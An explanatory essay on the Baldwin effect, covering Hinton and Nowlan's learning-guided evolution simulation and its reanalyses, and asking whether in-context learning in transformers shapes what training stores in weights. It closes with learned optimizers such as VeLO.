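The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson named the Baldwin effect in 1953, in an article that, the philosopher David Papineau notes, largely belittled it. Simpson divided the effect into three steps: individuals acquire a useful trait, genes that produce a similar trait turn up in the population, and selection spreads those genes. He thought this could happen and perhaps had, but according to Griffiths in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, he saw no major implications for evolutionary theory. Waddington objected that Simpson's steps were unconnected. If the right mutation simply arises, the earlier learning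 seems to have had nothing to do with it. Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation supplied a connection between the learning and the later genetic change.

### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

Hinton and Nowlan imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ arrangements (a little over a million) is useful. The others are equally useless, so getting 19 connections right is no better than getting none right, and no wrong arrangement indicates where the right one is. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three variants, or alleles. A 1 puts the connection in place, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? installs a switch that the organism must set for itself. We can take the useful arrangement to be the one with all 20 connections present.

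Learning in this model is deliberately crude. On each trial the organism sets its switches at random. If the arrangement is right, it keeps those settings. Otherwise it tries again, for up to 1,000 trials in all. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed.

An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness F. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, writes the formula as

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − g) / 1000

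where g is the number of guesses the organism needed. An organism born with twenty 1s needs none and has a fitness of 20. One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Each new generation has 1,000 organisms, and each child takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. A child that inherits a ? has to guess all over again, whatever setting its parent found.

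In the first generation, half the alleles are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. The chance of being born with twenty 1s is (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. The chance of being born with no 0s is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, so roughly three of the first 1,000 organisms could find the right arrangement by guessing.

Suppose an organism has five ? alleles and fifteen 1s. Each guess sets all five switches correctly with a chance of (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, so it needs 32 guesses on average. Its average fitness is

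1 + 19 × (1000 − 32) / 1000 ≈ 19.4

With more switches, some organisms run out of guesses. The averages below include these failures and assume that all the other alleles are 1.

| ? alleles | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average fitness | Gain from replacing one ? with a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 | 0.2% |
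| 0 | No guess needed | 20 | – |

Without learning, every row except the last would have a fitness of 1, and selection could not favor any organism over another until a perfect one appeared. With learning, each additional 1 makes success more likely or faster, so 1s spread one at a time. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you when you are getting close.

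Simpson's three steps lacked this connection. The 1 alleles were in the population all along, but having only some of them gave no advantage until guessing could make up for the missing ones.

### Why the last question marks linger

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0 alleles disappear within about 20 generations. But after 50 generations, 45% of the alleles were still ? and the other 55% were 1.

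Hinton and Nowlan explained that an organism can learn the last few settings in so few trials that there is little selection pressure to make them innate. In the table, an organism with a single ? needs two guesses on average, which lowers its fitness by 0.2%. In a population of 1,000, luck in who becomes a parent can outweigh such a small difference. Even with five ? alleles, an organism's fitness is only 3% below the maximum.

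But an average organism at generation 50 still had about nine ? alleles. Using an analysis Inman Harvey published in 1993, Turney puts its expected fitness at roughly 11.6. Replacing one of the nine with the correct allele would raise this to about 15.2, a gain of 31%, so weak selection can't explain why so many were left. They remained partly because the run was short. When Harvey continued to 500 generations, the ? alleles kept declining, although they never vanished. Turney attributes the remainder to genetic drift, because random mutation kept producing new ? alleles about as fast as selection removed them.

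The original simulation had no mutation. If every organism happens to have a ? at the same gene, no 1 can reappear there for selection to favor, so the fully innate solution can never evolve. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, show a run in which this happened at generation 91.

### What the original runs showed

Fontanari and Santos argue that the 1987 runs never demonstrated the Baldwin effect. In those runs, 0s disappear while ?s remain common, which shows, unsurprisingly, that selection favors the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect also requires the ? alleles to disappear, leaving a population that is born knowing what its ancestors learned. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) studies neural networks with some layers shaped by simulated evolution and others updated during a simulated lifetime, and it likewise states that this division does not by itself demonstrate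 a Baldwin effect.

To measure the effect, Fontanari and Santos ran each simulation until all 1,000 organisms were genetically identical, and repeated it between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting. With the original settings, the all-1 genotype took over in 16.7% of runs. This took 2,026 generations on average, about 40 times as long as the 1987 runs. Without learning, it took over in about 9 of every 100 million runs.

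They extrapolated the second figure from a curve fitted to simulations that started with a higher frequency of 1 alleles than the original 25%. The true value could be quite different, but even a hundredfold error would leave learning with a very large advantage.

Once the all-1 genotype has taken over, the population shows no sign that its ancestors ever guessed. Fontanari and Santos compare the ? alleles to scaffolding. Someone who examined only the final genes would not see that the 1s spread mainly because they shortened a search that took place during individual lives. This supports Mayr's critics, because an ultimate explanation of the genes has to mention a proximate process. Mayr's barrier still holds, though, since no setting an organism discovered ever entered its genes. A defender of the distinction can also repeat Cattell's point that the ability to guess was itself inherited.

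Learning was less necessary than Hinton and Nowlan supposed. They reported that simulated evolution without learning never solved the problem, and argued that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its combination of genes. The biologist John Maynard Smith made the same claim in a 1987 article on their work. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari showed in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) that the claim is wrong when 1s and 0s are equally common.

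Suppose a perfect organism mates with a random partner. If the child takes only its last gene from the partner, it is perfect with a chance of 1/2. If it takes the last two, the chance is 1/4, and so on. There are 19 equally likely places to switch from one parent to the other, so the average chance is

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) / 19 ≈ 1/19

A perfect organism has 20 times the normal fitness, so by this count it can expect 20/19, or about 1.05, perfect children, just enough for its type to grow in number. In simulations with 1,000 organisms, the perfect genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs, in under 150 generations.

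However, the calculation depends on the starting mix of alleles. In the 1987 simulation only a quarter of the alleles began as 1s, and a ? is no better than a 0 to an organism that can't learn. The sum in parentheses becomes 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3, and the expected number of perfect children falls to 20/57, about 0.35. So the original argument about mating seems to hold for that starting population, but it fails as a general claim.

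The starting mix of alleles also determines whether learning helps. When nearly half of the alleles began as 1s and ? alleles were rare, Fontanari and Santos found that learning made the innate solution less likely to take over. They don't give a reason. A possible one, based on the table, is that a perfect organism then has a fair chance of arising without learning, and learning gives it rivals with one or two ? alleles that are almost as fit.

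### What learning costs

The number of guesses matters for a similar reason. The innate solution was most likely to take over when organisms could make about 2^(0.4 × 20), or 256, guesses. With 256 guesses, an organism with five ? alleles has an average fitness of 20 − 19 × 32/256, or 17.6, compared with 19.4 when it has 1,000 guesses. Each remaining ? therefore lowers fitness more, and selection against ? alleles is stronger. With very few guesses, almost no organism finds the solution, so learning can't guide evolution.

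Evolution would not settle on the best guess limit by itself. When Fontanari and Santos let organisms inherit different limits, from 1 to 2,000, selection favored the higher ones. The fitness formula divides the guesses used by the guesses allowed, so if two organisms both succeed on guess 32, the one with the higher limit is fitter. A higher limit therefore benefits the individual, but it makes the population less likely to reach the innate solution.

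Mayley made cost the center of his account. Learning uses energy, wastes time that an animal could have spent being competent, and leads to mistakes, some of which are fatal. If an organism is born with behavior I and learns behavior J, its fitness is

F = f(J) − C(I, J)

where f(J) is the fitness of an organism that has J from birth and C(I, J) is the cost of getting from I to J. Early on, selection favors organisms that can reach J at all. Once they all can, they differ only in what it costs them, so selection favors those born closer to J. In the 1987 model, C is 0.019 for each guess.

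Learning that carries no fitness penalty therefore shouldn't lead to innate behavior. Engineers who combine evolution with learning often train each candidate network and then score only the trained result. This score doesn't penalize learning, so there is no selection pressure to do without it.

Mayley adds a second condition, neighborhood correlation, which requires that behaviors close together for a learner also have similar genotypes. The 1987 model satisfies this automatically because each connection has its own gene, so replacing a ? with a 1 always brings an organism one step closer to the solution. In a real animal, a behavior that takes one afternoon to learn might need dozens of coordinated genetic changes to become innate. Hinton and Nowlan thought their argument would still hold if each gene influenced many connections, but on Mayley's account it would hold only where nearby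 behaviors still had similar genotypes.

Houghton shows that forming groups, like learning, can give value to an incomplete set of genes. His simulated organisms can't learn, and each of their 20 genes is either 1 or 0. At each step they form random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for every gene, at least one member has a 1. Members of a successful group are more likely to become parents, especially if the group succeeds early.

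Initially, each gene has a 30% chance of being 1, so about one of the 256 groups succeeds. The average number of 1s per organism then rises quickly to 16 and more slowly toward 20. It slows because, when 80% of the genes are 1, the chance that all four members of a group lack a particular 1 is only 0.2⁴. The group therefore succeeds 97% of the time, and more 1s help little. When Houghton also favored organisms that could succeed alone, the average rose rapidly all the way to 20. He offers this as a demonstration, not a proof, and it applies only to abilities that animals can pool.

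### Predictable surroundings and recognizable success

Hinton and Nowlan distinguish their argument from a more common one, that learning is useful because the world is unpredictable. They accept that argument but say that the Baldwin effect concerns "complex co-adaptations to predictable aspects of the environment".

A variation on the model shows how the Baldwin effect differs from the common argument for learning. Suppose the right settings for 15 of the connections never change, while those for the other five change at random in every generation. An organism with fixed alleles for those five gets all five right one time in 32, so even if its other genes are perfect, its average fitness is 20/32 + 31/32, or about 1.6. With the same other genes, an organism with five ? alleles averages 19.4. Selection will therefore keep those five ? alleles indefinitely, which is the common argument for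 learning. The Baldwin effect concerns the other 15 connections, where guessing helps selection find settings that organisms can eventually be born with.

The two arguments lead to opposite predictions about how long learning lasts, so it matters which one a piece of evidence supports. If a population has kept its ability to learn, that may only mean that its surroundings vary.

The other requirement, given in a footnote, is that the organism must recognize the right arrangement when it finds it, because otherwise it would go on flipping its switches. Suppose it did keep flipping them, and its fitness depended on the share of its 1,000 trials spent with the right arrangement. An organism with five ? alleles would have the right arrangement in one trial out of 32 on average, so its fitness would be 1 + 19/32, or about 1.6, instead of 19.4. With ten ? alleles, its fitness would be 1.02. Selection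 could still favor organisms with one or two switches to set, but those with many more would have almost no advantage.

Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, thought it sounded almost absurd that an organism should know when its own brain is wired correctly, but not far-fetched that it should know when it has found something good. Lloyd Morgan's experiments on newborn chicks, which Radick describes, fit the second idea. The chicks pecked at two kinds of caterpillar, found one kind nasty, and afterward ate only the other. They had to learn which caterpillars to avoid, but didn't have to learn to dislike the taste.

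Hinton and Nowlan conclude that the ability to recognize success must come before the Baldwin effect, so the effect can't explain where that ability first came from. They also suggest that some inborn traits may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors pursued through their behavior.

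## Does in-context learning shape what training stores?

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, organisms that could find a solution by guessing helped selection find the genes for it. Something similar could happen in training if a network first learned to read answers from its context and later stored them in its weights. The early ability might speed up the storing, slow it down or make no difference. Either of the first two would make the steering claim true, but only a speed-up would resemble the Baldwin effect.

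### An ability that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated Chan and colleagues' experiment, in which a network could label a handwritten character either by copying the label from the sequence or by recalling it from its weights. They trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000.

The network first became good at copying, as measured on characters with new random labels. With more training it lost this ability, while its training error kept falling and its accuracy at recalling labels without help from the sequence slowly rose. Researchers call it transience when a strategy appears during training and later gives way to another.

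Chan and colleagues had already seen copying fade when some training sequences contained no matching character, which isn't surprising because copying can't solve those. In the longer runs, copying could solve every sequence and still faded. Singh and colleagues suggest this happens because attention always leaves a small share for irrelevant tokens. A network that copies would then give the right label slightly less than full probability, so training could still lower the error by storing the label.

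Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Raising the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 slowed the decline of copying, perhaps because the network saw each character less often. A moderately skewed mix of common and rare characters delayed both the peak and the decline of copying, but copying never appeared with a very skewed mix.

When training included a moderate penalty on large weights (regularization), copying lasted until the end of the experiment. It also lasted longer when the penalty applied only to the image encoder or only to the small networks between the attention layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). A penalty on the attention layers alone didn't help. Other research suggests that MLPs hold much of a model's stored information, so these results fit the idea that copying fades because storage competes with it.

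These networks were not language models, but copying also faded when the researchers replaced the images with token representations from Meta's LLaMA models. Singh and colleagues think that text's large vocabulary and many rare words may explain why nobody had reported the same fading in large language models by 2023.

### Stable environments and reliable cues

Biologists expect selection to favor plasticity where conditions change often and reliable cues reveal the change, and fixed traits where conditions are stable. Ku, Griffiths and Chan tested the corresponding prediction for networks in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. They trained four-layer transformers on two tasks and varied how stable each task was and how reliable the prompt was.

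| | Sine waves | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The height of a wave at a new point | The hidden label of a character, 0 or 1 |
| Prompt | 10 points from the wave | 2 labeled characters, one matching the question |
| Reliability of the cue | Less or more random noise in the points | Chance that a label in the prompt is correct, from 50% to 100% |
| Stability | Share of the wave's size and position that carries over to the next training step | Chance that a character keeps its label at the next training step |

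A wave has the form A·sin(x + φ). If θ stands for its size A and position φ at step t, the rule for the next wave is

θ_t = α·θ_{t−1} + (1 − α)·θ_new

where θ_new is a fresh random draw. With α = 1 the wave never changes, and with α = 0 every step brings a new one. For characters, α = 2γ − 1, where γ is the chance that a label stays the same from one step to the next.

To find out which strategy a network relied on, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts from an unrelated task, so that the context and the weights implied different answers. They then calculated

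S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

where E_context measures how far the network's answer was from the one the prompt implied, and E_weights how far it was from the one the current training task implied. If these errors are 0.1 and 0.9, S is 0.9. A score near 1 means that the network relied on the context, and a score near 0 means that it relied on its weights. A score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a network that had learned neither strategy would also get about 0.5.

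They combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of reliability on each task and tried nine vocabulary sizes in a further experiment. They trained three networks for each of these 273 settings, 819 in total.

Stable tasks favored in-weights learning, and the preference for context dropped sharply as α approached 1. Volatile tasks with reliable cues favored in-context learning. On the character task, cue reliability mattered most wherever α was below 0.95.

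A rough calculation suggests why storing labels helped only when they were very stable. Each training step used 128 sequences, so if the questions covered the 1,623 characters evenly, each character came up about once every 13 steps. At α = 0.95, the correlation between a character's label now and its label 13 steps later is 0.95¹³, or about 0.5, so a stored label would be a poor guide by the time the network needed it. At α = 0.999, the correlation is 0.99.

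When every label in the prompt was correct, networks still relied on the context at the end of training, even though the labels never changed. Biologists, by contrast, expect plasticity to disappear in a perfectly stable environment because maintaining it is a burden. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may be almost no burden for a transformer, or that storing the labels was too hard to learn.

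The errors show how little training had to gain from storage here. If the prompt is right 95% of the time, a network that copies does best by giving the label in the prompt a probability of 0.95. Its average error is then

−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

When a label never changes, storing it can bring the error close to zero, so training keeps pushing toward storage. With perfect cues, copying can also bring the error close to zero, and most of that push disappears. In Mayley's account of the Baldwin effect, there is likewise no selection pressure to replace learning that carries no fitness penalty.

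But Ku and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 steps. In the 2023 experiments, which also used fixed labels and perfect cues, copying had not yet peaked at 500,000 steps. The networks and tasks differ, so copying need not peak at the same point in both, but longer training might have removed the exception.

### Which strategy comes first

The strategies also appeared in a different order in the two tasks. With fixed character labels, networks relied on the context early in training and gradually shifted to their weights. With sine waves at medium stability (α = 0.8), they relied on their weights first and on the context later.

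Ku and colleagues attribute this to how hard each strategy is to learn. Storing the character labels requires a network to memorize all 1,623, while copying needs only a circuit that matches the question to the prompt. Storing one sine wave is easy, but fitting a new wave to ten points requires something like a regression algorithm inside the forward pass.

They measured the cost of a strategy by adding up a network's errors over the whole of training:

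cost = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x_t, θ_{t−1})

θ_{t−1} stands for the weights just before the network learns from example t, so a network that learns quickly has a low total. To measure each strategy separately, the researchers trained networks in settings where only one strategy was very useful. In-context learning had the lower total for characters, and in-weights learning had the lower total for waves. In both cases, the strategy with the lower total appeared first.

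They then made the labels easier to store by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with α = 0.999 and prompts that were right 95% of the time. Seeing each of N characters at least once takes about N·ln N random draws, or roughly 12,000 for the full set and 460 for the small one. Networks trained on the full set relied on the context from early on, while those trained on 100 characters first relied on their weights, scoring below 0.2, and later switched to the context. Labels still changed occasionally, so the stored ones could go out of date, which may be why these networks stopped relying on them.

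A network's shift from reading a label in its context to recalling it from its weights resembles genetic assimilation in Waddington's flies, a parallel that Ku and colleagues draw. But the order of events doesn't show that reading helped the network store anything, because a slow process finishes later than a fast one whether or not the fast one helped. The runs that began with in-weights learning also show that a network can store a single wave, or 100 labels, without relying on the context first.

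Ku and colleagues leave open whether early in-context learning speeds up in-weights learning on complex tasks, which would be a Baldwin effect. The conference slides for *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* also present this as a question for future research.

### Two strategies that share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied transience in a network with only two attention layers, small enough to analyze in detail. Each input contained two labeled characters and a question about one of them. The 12,800 characters each had a fixed label.

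One of their tests swapped the two labels in the prompt. Suppose training had always paired "blick" with 7 and "dax" with 3, and the prompt pairs "blick" with 3 and "dax" with 7. A network that copies will answer 3 for "blick", and one that recalls will answer 7. The network mostly copied early in training, then copied and recalled about equally often, and finally recalled almost every time.

However, the network never learned to recall labels without seeing them in the prompt. At the end of training, it could usually give the right label if that label appeared anywhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong character. When the label was missing, it was right 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for random guessing. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. Every training sequence contained the right label, so the network had little reason to learn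 to recall it on its own.

Both strategies use heads in the second layer to find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. Copying by example also needs heads in the first layer that mark each label with the character before it, as in the induction circuit. As the network switched strategies, those first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the label itself, while the second layer hardly changed.

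This sharing helped in-context learning form. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only copying labels from the examples could work, a new network made little progress for a long time. Once they gave it the trained second layer from the earlier network, it learned quickly.

That second layer might have been useful because the earlier network had itself learned in context for a while. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on sequences that only context-constrained recall could solve. Its second layer also helped a new network learn in context, but only if they took it when the network had trained on between about 10 and 32 million sequences. Before that it wasn't developed enough, and afterward it had probably become too specialized.

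They therefore found that the slow strategy helps the fast one, the reverse of the Baldwin effect. They also found that a one-layer network learned context-constrained recall just as well, even though it never learned in context. This shows that recall doesn't need in-context learning first, but they didn't report whether recall developed earlier or later without it.

### How copying could both help and hinder

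Singh and colleagues also built a small mathematical model of the two strategies. They used vectors, but single numbers are enough to show how it works. Let a be the part that only copying needs, d the part that only recall needs, and b and c the shared parts. If every part should end up at 1, the error is

L = [(1 − abc)² + 0.1] × (1 − dbc)² + 0.1·a²d²

The first 0.1 makes copying slightly worse than recall in the long run, and the last term penalizes a network for keeping both strategies. When a, b and c are 1 and d is 0, the network only copies and the error is 0.1. When b, c and d are 1 and a is 0, it only recalls and the error is 0. In the simulation, d had 160 entries while the other parts had 20 each, so recall formed more slowly. Copying rose and then disappeared, as in the real network.

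The model also suggests how copying could affect the formation of recall. Leaving out the penalty, the push that training gives d is

2 × [(1 − abc)² + 0.1] × (1 − dbc) × bc

| State of the network | Push on d |
|---|---|
| Start of training, all four parts at 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Copying complete (a, b and c at 1), d at 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Shared parts complete but no copying (b and c at 1, a at 0), d at 0.1 | 1.98 |

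Learning to copy builds the shared parts, which raises the push on d from 0.02 to 0.18. But copying also removes most of the error, so the push is only about a tenth of what it would be if the shared parts had formed without copying. Whether copying speeds up or delays recall overall depends on how long the shared parts would have taken to form without it, which a calculation at three fixed moments can't show.

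The simulation shows a small sign of interference. Recall briefly got worse when copying was almost complete, before it improved for good. Singh and colleagues then found a similar dip in the real network's results, though they don't fully understand its cause.

Copying was normally at a disadvantage because the question showed a different drawing of the character from the one in the prompt, which made matching harder. They also tried using the same drawing in both places. Copying then lasted until the end of training, and in a 12-layer network it showed no sign of fading. So the network kept relying on its context when the context was good enough, even though it could have stored the fixed labels.

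### Transience without any help

Other explanations also predict transience, so transience alone isn't evidence that the two strategies affect each other. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one task, a network predicted the color of the next ball drawn from an urn. It could store the mix of colors in every urn from training and work out which urn it was seeing, or it could count the colors drawn so far. Storing the mixes is more accurate on familiar urns but more complex, while counting also works on new ones.

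In their theory, training starts with a bias toward the simple strategy, and evidence for the accurate one builds up. In slightly simplified notation,

log odds of storing = g × N^(1−r) × ΔL − C

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the average error that storing saves, C is the extra complexity of storing, and g and r are constants. The network switches when the two terms are equal, at

N* = [C / (g × ΔL)]^(1/(1−r))

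If r were 0.5, for example, tripling C would make the switch take nine times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that the time to transience grew faster than the number of tasks. If storing barely reduces error, N* becomes so large that the switch may never happen. That would also fit the runs with perfect cues.

They fitted three constants to each kind of task, and the theory then predicted the networks' outputs very closely. It treats the strategies as competing and doesn't need either to help the other. But the close fit doesn't rule out that one strategy helps or hinders the other, because the fitted constants could hide an effect that was similar in every run.

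Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, give stronger reasons to expect hindrance. Their network, one attention layer followed by an MLP, had to label an item as positive or negative after seeing 100 labeled items. It memorized the items when training included far fewer than about 10,000 different ones, and learned in context when training included far more. Near that threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights usually ended up with one strategy or the other.

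In their simplified version of this network, the MLP memorizes, attention learns in context, and the network adds the two scores. The two parts share no weights, but both are trained on the error of the combined score. Once the context supplies the right answer, that error is smaller, so training does less to make the MLP memorize the answer, as in the "blick" calculation.

Memorizing also prevents in-context learning if it finishes first. Before in-context learning appears, memorizing goes on at its normal pace and gradually reduces the error that the attention layer could learn from. Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed to memorize grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly reports that memorizing slows as the training data become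 more varied, while a generalizing circuit forms at about the same time regardless.

So in this model the steering claim is true, and early in-context learning delays storage. But the model shows transience only when the penalty is stronger on the attention weights than on the MLP, whereas the 2023 experiments found transience with no penalty. It also assumes that the two strategies are independent, which wasn't true of the network with shared second-layer heads.

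### Selection and gradients

Biologists' arguments for the Baldwin effect may not apply to neural network training, because natural selection depends only on the result of an animal's learning, while weight updates also depend on how the network used its context.

*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) compares selection and gradients as ways to find starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. The evolutionary method trains each network briefly, then scores it and discards what it learned, so offspring inherit only the starting weights, with mutations. The gradient method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), traces the error after learning back through the learning steps to the starting weights.

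Suppose the network has one weight θ and a task whose ideal value is 10, with error ½(θ − 10)². Starting from θ = 0, one learning step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 1 and leaves an error of 40.5. The error after learning is

½ × 0.9² × (θ − 10)²

and its slope at θ = 0 is −8.1. MAML can therefore tell from this single lifetime that the starting weight should be higher. Selection has only the score of 40.5, which means nothing until there is another network to compare it with. One that starts at 1 ends with an error of 32.8, so it leaves more offspring.

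An ordinary transformer is closer to MAML than to an evolving population. Its forward pass takes the place of MAML's learning steps, and each training update adjusts the weights that carried out the in-context computation. As in the evolutionary method, though, the network still loses what it learned from a context when that context ends.

On a test with sine waves, evolution did about as well as MAML, although Fernando and colleagues say that MAML needs less data in simple cases. Each network had ten points and five learning steps to fit a new wave. After evolution, a network produced a sine wave before it had learned anything, so the general shape had become innate. It still had to learn the details, because the wave changed from one lifetime to the next and no fixed network could do better than an average wave.

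They also evolved controllers for a simulated cheetah. When it had to run alternately forward and backward, the networks that discarded their learned weights did best, while those that passed them to their offspring could only run backward. When the target speed rose in small steps, passing on learned weights worked better, since each speed was a good starting point for the next. The forward-backward comparison rests on only five runs.

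So selection can build learning into a network without tracing errors through the learning. That doesn't mean in-context learning speeds up storage in a transformer, because the networks Fernando and colleagues evolved learned by changing their weights, and evolution produced a better starting point for learning rather than a stored answer.

Another reason to doubt that memorizing labels would benefit from a Baldwin effect is that partial solutions were worthless without learning in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, whereas training on labels rewards them from the start, with or without in-context learning. A network that guesses evenly among 12,800 labels has an error of 9.46. If it makes the right label ten times as likely as any other, the error falls to 7.16, even though that label still has a probability of only 0.08%.

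### An experiment that could settle it

A test of the steering claim would compare what two otherwise identical networks store when only one can learn in context. To look for a Baldwin effect, researchers would also have to measure how quickly each network stores the answers, for example by counting the training sequences it needs to reach 90% accuracy on questions whose answers are not in the prompt.

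It can be hard to block in-context learning without blocking anything else. It is easy in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified network, because one can hold the attention score at zero and leave the MLP alone. Their equations predict that the blocked network will memorize faster. In the two-layer network from 2025, storage also needs the heads that copy labels, so switching those off would prevent both strategies. It would be better to stop the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which in-context learning needs and context-constrained recall doesn't. The prompts that test storage would then have to include the right label.

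A blocked network has also lost some capacity, which could slow it down for reasons unrelated to in-context learning. A third network should therefore lose a similar number of connections that in-context learning doesn't use. Each version would need many runs, because Nguyen and Reddy found that in-context learning appears at very different times depending on the starting weights.

If the blocked networks stored the answers more slowly than both kinds of control, early in-context learning would be helping training store them, as in the Baldwin effect. If they stored them faster, early in-context learning would be slowing storage, but the steering claim would still be true. If the blocked networks matched the controls in both how fast they stored answers and what they stored, that would count against the steering claim for that task.

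Some existing results suggest that networks store information faster without in-context learning. In the 2023 experiments, networks stored labels when the sequences contained nothing to copy, but did so only very slowly when copying worked. Both the training data and the networks' strategy differed between these cases, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The choice of task matters as much as the method of blocking. Labels are easy to store one at a time, so a scaffold would help little. A fairer test of the Baldwin effect would use a task in which storing part of the answer barely helps until several parts are in place. If in-context learning built some of those parts early, the network might store the rest much sooner than it could without that help, even though it had less error left to learn from.

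## Where explanations by origin stop: learned optimizers

In an ordinary model, the regress claim did little to weaken Mayr's distinction, because the chain of origins soon ended at a training rule that people wrote. But engineers can also train the rule. A network then gets its mechanisms from a rule that has its own training history, and one can ask what produced that history.

### Training the rule

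Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it takes two loops. The inner loop is ordinary training, which changes a network's weights θ one step at a time, except that the rule for changing them now has adjustable numbers of its own, φ:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + g(∇f(θ_t), φ)

Here f is the error on the current task, ∇f is its gradient, and g is the rule. In plain gradient descent, g is −η·∇f, and the only number to set is the step size η. The outer loop scores φ by how well the inner loop did with it,

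L(φ) = average over tasks of f(θ_final)

and then changes φ to lower this score, for example with a gradient step of its own:

φ_new = φ_old − β·∇L(φ_old)

MAML also has two loops, but its outer loop learns the starting weights and leaves the rule alone.

A network with one weight is enough to show both loops. Suppose θ always starts at 0 and each task has the error (θ − m)², with a different target m each time. The rule multiplies the gradient by φ and subtracts the result from θ, and the inner loop takes one step. With φ = 0.1 and m = 3, the gradient is −6, so θ moves to 0.6 and the error falls from 9 to 5.76. As a function of φ, the error after the step is 9(1 − 2φ)², which has a slope of −28.8 at φ = 0.1. An outer step with β = 0.01 therefore raises φ to 0.388.

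The next task has m = −2. With the new φ, θ moves to −1.55 and the error falls from 4 to 0.20. With the old φ, it would have fallen only to 2.56. The network kept only φ from the first task and discarded the 0.6 it had reached, which would have been no use on the second. More tasks of this kind would bring φ close to 0.5, which solves any of them in one step.

That rule works very well on these tasks but fails badly on slightly different ones. For example, if the error is 4(θ − m)², each step with φ = 0.5 triples the distance to the target. For m = 3, θ goes from 0 to 12, then −24, then 84.

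### VeLO and its failures

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the single number φ with a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Each weight being trained had its own copy of this learned optimizer, and the copies shared the parameters φ but kept separate states. The researchers trained the optimizer on 100-step runs of a small network that recognized handwritten digits, and there it beat the standard hand-designed rules. It also did well when the digit network had twice as many units or an extra layer, but it failed when they changed the function that each unit applies to its input.

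While a learned optimizer trains another network, its own parameters φ stay fixed and its state changes with the gradients it receives. It is a frozen network that adapts to its input, as a language model adapts to a prompt.

In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues scaled the idea up at Google. Their optimizer also takes in the training error and the fraction of the run completed. The outer loop used evolution strategies. This method makes small random changes to φ, trains networks to the end with each version, and moves φ toward the versions that finish with the lowest error. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or about 4,000 TPU-months.

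On a set of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO trained networks faster than Adam, a widely used hand-designed rule, even after the researchers tuned Adam's step size for each task. On about half the tasks it was more than four times faster. It also learned to take small steps at the start and again toward the end, though nobody had programmed it to.

Its failures match gaps in its own training:

| Situation | What happened | What VeLO's training had contained |
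|---|---|---|
| Networks with more than about 500 million weights | It fell behind tuned rules, and was unstable on an 8-billion-weight language model | Very few tasks even 5% of that size |
| Runs of 200,000 steps or more | Results got worse than with shorter runs | Runs of up to 20,000 steps, then some of up to 200,000 |
| Continuing a finished run | The error often jumped or drifted upward | Only runs that began from random weights |
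| Teaching a simulated ant to walk | It did worse than Adam, and in one version the ant just stood still | No tasks with rewards |

The last column gives an explanation by origin, but of the optimizer rather than the networks it trained. To explain why a particular language model became unstable, one would have to look two levels up, first to the optimizer that trained it and then to how that optimizer was trained.

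In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed rules at default settings on four larger tasks, and found that it was neither consistently better nor faster. VeLO's makers had said it needed no tuning, but a user has to tell it how many steps to expect. On one task VeLO reached the target error in time only when given the shorter of two step counts, and on another only when given the longer.

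Recent learned optimizers take far less computation to train. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put VeLO's training at about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, and trained their own optimizer in 4.5 hours on a single GPU. They trained it on small networks and four sets of tiny images, yet it stayed stable while training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than those networks, and did about as well as a carefully tuned version of Adam.

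The main reason seems to be that Celo2 learns less. VeLO learned both the size and the direction of its steps. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, scales every update to a standard size, and borrows a further correction from Muon, a recent hand-designed rule. An earlier version that also learned the step sizes did not generalize to large networks.

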